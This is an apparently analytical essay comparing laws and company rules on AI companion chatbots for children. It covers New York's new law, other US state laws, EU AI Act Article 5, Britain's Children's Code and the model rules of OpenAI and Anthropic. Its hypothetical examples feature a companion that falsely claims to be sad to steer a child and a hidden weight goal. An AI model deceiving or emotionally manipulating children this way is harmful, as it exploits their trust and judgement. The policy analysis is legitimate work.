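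In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez responds to calls for delay by arguing that the longer legislators wait, the more children remain vulnerable. This is persuasive for banning chatbots from claiming emotions, because a child loses very little when a machine stops pretending to be sad. It is less persuasive for banning chatbot memory, because that ban has obvious drawbacks.

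In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, set out the main case against an earlier version of the bill. It argued that legislators should first see how the state's 2025 law on AI companions worked, since that law had been in force for less than six months. It also warned that the bill would cover AI tutors and accessibility tools, and that losing them would particularly hurt poorer students who can't afford private tuition. Its examples include a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer" and a mental health tool that asks "How are you feeling?"

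Legislators met some of these objections when they dropped the ban on "I" and the right of private users to sue. They also added the exemption for research and technical assistance, though it won't cover a tutor that can discuss anything. The law bans features, which a company can remove without withdrawing the product, so the Business Council overstated the effect when it claimed the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential technology. A tutor could say "That's correct, and you showed every step" instead of offering its own opinion. The objections to the memory limit and the ban on unprompted questions still apply to the signed law.

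Age checks also create a privacy risk. A company must confirm that users are adults before offering them the banned features, so the Business Council fears that companies will collect sensitive data about everyone. The final text requires companies to delete this data immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it, because someone still has to handle the data before deleting it.

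Ambrose (2026) takes a different approach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The report does not discuss S9051B by name, but it opposes age checks for all users and advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". It recommends that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps can identify child users without collecting more information. Parents could then choose controls that suit their own child.

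Relying on parental controls would spare adults the age checks and allow for differences between families. But it depends on parents having the time and knowledge to use the controls, and it gives little protection when the parent wants the manipulation. Mia's father might turn on the sad companion if it got her to bed, and Leo's mother wanted the hidden weight goal. The law could also combine parental controls with a ban on certain features, for example by letting a family choose what a coach remembers but forbidding it to claim feelings.

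The law's most serious problem is its vague wording. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Because penalties can reach $25,000, a cautious company may remove praise and friendly questions that legislators never meant to ban. The attorney general could prevent much of this by publishing examples before the law takes effect, much as the European Commission has done.

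### Twelve other state laws

Most American states that regulate companion chatbots have been less strict. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that states had passed by September 2026, including New York's 2025 law. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

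Telling Mia that her companion is a machine wouldn't protect her much, since people can become attached to things they know aren't sentient. Ten of the laws go further when the user is a child. They generally require parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation, dependency, and features that maximise engagement, such as points or rewards.

Whether the ban covers an engagement feature depends partly on the feature's purpose. The ban would clearly target a streak that rewards Mia for talking to her companion every day. A streak that rewards her for switching the companion off uses the same pressure for the opposite purpose, so it might be lawful. The rules on emotional manipulation are more likely to cover the sad message.

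The phrase "reasonable measures" also gives companies a defence that New York doesn't clearly offer. If a company trains its model not to claim feelings, tests it and screens its messages, but one "I'll be sad" still gets through, the company could point to its precautions under most of the other laws. New York's definition covers a feature that produces such a message "at any point" in a conversation, and Brinsa reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected output might be enough. Connecticut takes a third approach, forbidding companies to offer children a chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions.

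California's 2025 law even requires a nudge. A company that knows a user is a child must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. This prompt is honest and for the child's own good, but it wouldn't be much use at bedtime, because if Mia opened her companion at eight, the first reminder might not come until eleven.

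In September 2026 California added another law, which will require companies to assess the risks a chatbot poses to children and submit to independent audits. An audit could find problems that nobody had thought to list, such as an app that learns to make its loneliest users feel guilty. It would also let a company keep useful features it could show were safe. But parents would have to rely on the auditor's judgment, whereas they can see for themselves when a companion says it is sad.

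### Manipulation and harm in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans some uses of AI completely, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers manipulation and applies only when all of these conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
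2. The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It is better suited to cases involving children because it doesn't require a deceptive technique, but it still requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

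The sad companion could easily meet the first three conditions. It deceives Mia about its feelings, her guilt may override her judgement, and she goes to bed when she would otherwise have stayed up. But an early night does her no significant harm, so Article 5 probably doesn't forbid the message. The same is true of the invented statistic.

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, first published in 2025, illustrate this with a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission doesn't consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, because any discomfort is temporary and the long-term benefits outweigh it. On this reasoning, a company could influence someone in a way they can't detect, as long as the influence is good for their health.

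That may be a sensible limit for an outright ban with large fines, but it ignores what is wrong with manipulation apart from its results. Many smokers want to give up, so the chatbot may help them do what they have already decided to do, whereas Leo has decided not to lose weight. If a hidden setting persuaded him to eat a little less and did him no significant harm, Article 5 wouldn't protect his decision.

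The ban would matter more if a companion's effects built up. Under the Act, harm can accumulate over time, and the guidelines list scale and duration as factors to consider. A year of guilt that left a child with lasting anxiety could therefore qualify. But if such harm were rare, a company might argue that it was not "reasonably likely" for any particular child, no matter how many children suffered it in total. Regulators could answer by citing the guidelines' emphasis on scale, but they would first need data that only the company may have.

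Europe's approach works best where the danger is serious and foreseeable. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that uses digital rewards to encourage children to try increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. An AI companion that pushed a vulnerable girl towards an eating disorder would be another strong candidate for the ban, even if its makers meant to improve her health.

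### Nudging for well-being in Britain

Britain's Children's Code is more permissive about health nudges. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, issued it in 2020 for online services that children are likely to use. The regulator considers the Code's fifteen standards when deciding whether a company has complied with data protection law. The Code exempts counselling and preventive health services but covers general fitness and well-being apps, so it would apply to Mia's app.

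One of the Code's standards covers nudges, which it describes as features that lead users along the designer's preferred path. Companies should not use them to get children to provide unnecessary personal data or turn off privacy protections. For example, a company would breach the standard if it used a large green "yes" button beside a tiny grey "no" to get Mia to share her location.

The Code then suggests that companies consider nudges that support children's health and well-being, such as directing them to helpful resources or offering pause and save buttons. A company that uses personal data for this still needs a lawful basis and must explain what it is doing, but the regulator considers such use likely to be fair. Mia's ordinary bedtime reminder fits this description well. So does reminding her of the goal she set the day before, though New York's memory limit would probably forbid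 that.

Elsewhere, the Code warns companies against using children's data to keep them engaged and against suggesting that children will lose out if they stop. An AI companion that says "I'll be sad if you go" would therefore go against the Code. But the standard on nudges doesn't clearly forbid "I'll be sad if you stay up", which uses the same false emotion to end the conversation.

Judging nudges by their purpose leaves room for useful ones. But a company can describe almost any prompt as good for children, and even a sincere purpose doesn't make an invented feeling true. Other standards in the Code could help, including a general duty to consider the child's best interests. The Code's reach is limited, though, because it concerns personal data, and a company can send the sad message without any.

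The Code gives Leo some protection that Article 5 lacks. Companies that provide parental controls should give the child suitable information about them and show an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring the child. A weight goal that his mother can add without his knowledge seems hard to reconcile with that standard.

### What AI companies require of their own models

Developers' rules can cover conduct that the law does not, because a company can tell its model not to mislead children without defining "mislead" precisely enough for a court. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. In December 2025 it added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships and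 support, and be especially careful about body image and disordered eating. They should not take part in romantic role-play with teenagers or help them hide dangerous behaviour from their caregivers.

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off its memory. Parents can't read the conversations, but they may receive an alert if the company detects signs of serious distress. This is close to the right balance between safety and privacy for a fifteen-year-old. Quiet hours also work as a bedtime rule without any emotional appeal, although the teenager can open another app.

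Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 or over, but lets other companies build products for younger people on its models if they add safeguards. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should appeal to someone's emotions only when this is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The sad message fails this test because the feeling it describes isn't real. A reminder that Mia hates being tired in class could pass, if she does hate it and the reminder concerns tonight's bedtime.

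The constitution also says that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. An adult who asks for help with a spreadsheet may be glad never to learn the formula. This standard is harder to apply to a ten-year-old who needs a story from her AI companion to fall asleep, because she may not yet be able to judge the downsides of that habit.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. This prevents emotional appeals in those conversations, as long as the company can identify its younger users, but it also ends any help the conversations might have given them.

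A company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, which it can't do with a statute, and parents usually can't check whether its models follow the rules. Many children use products that one company has built on another's model. If the maker of Mia's app instructed a well-behaved model to play a lonely bear who hates late nights, the model developer's rules might or might not stop it. Under New York's law, the company that provides the bear to Mia would be responsible for what the bear said.
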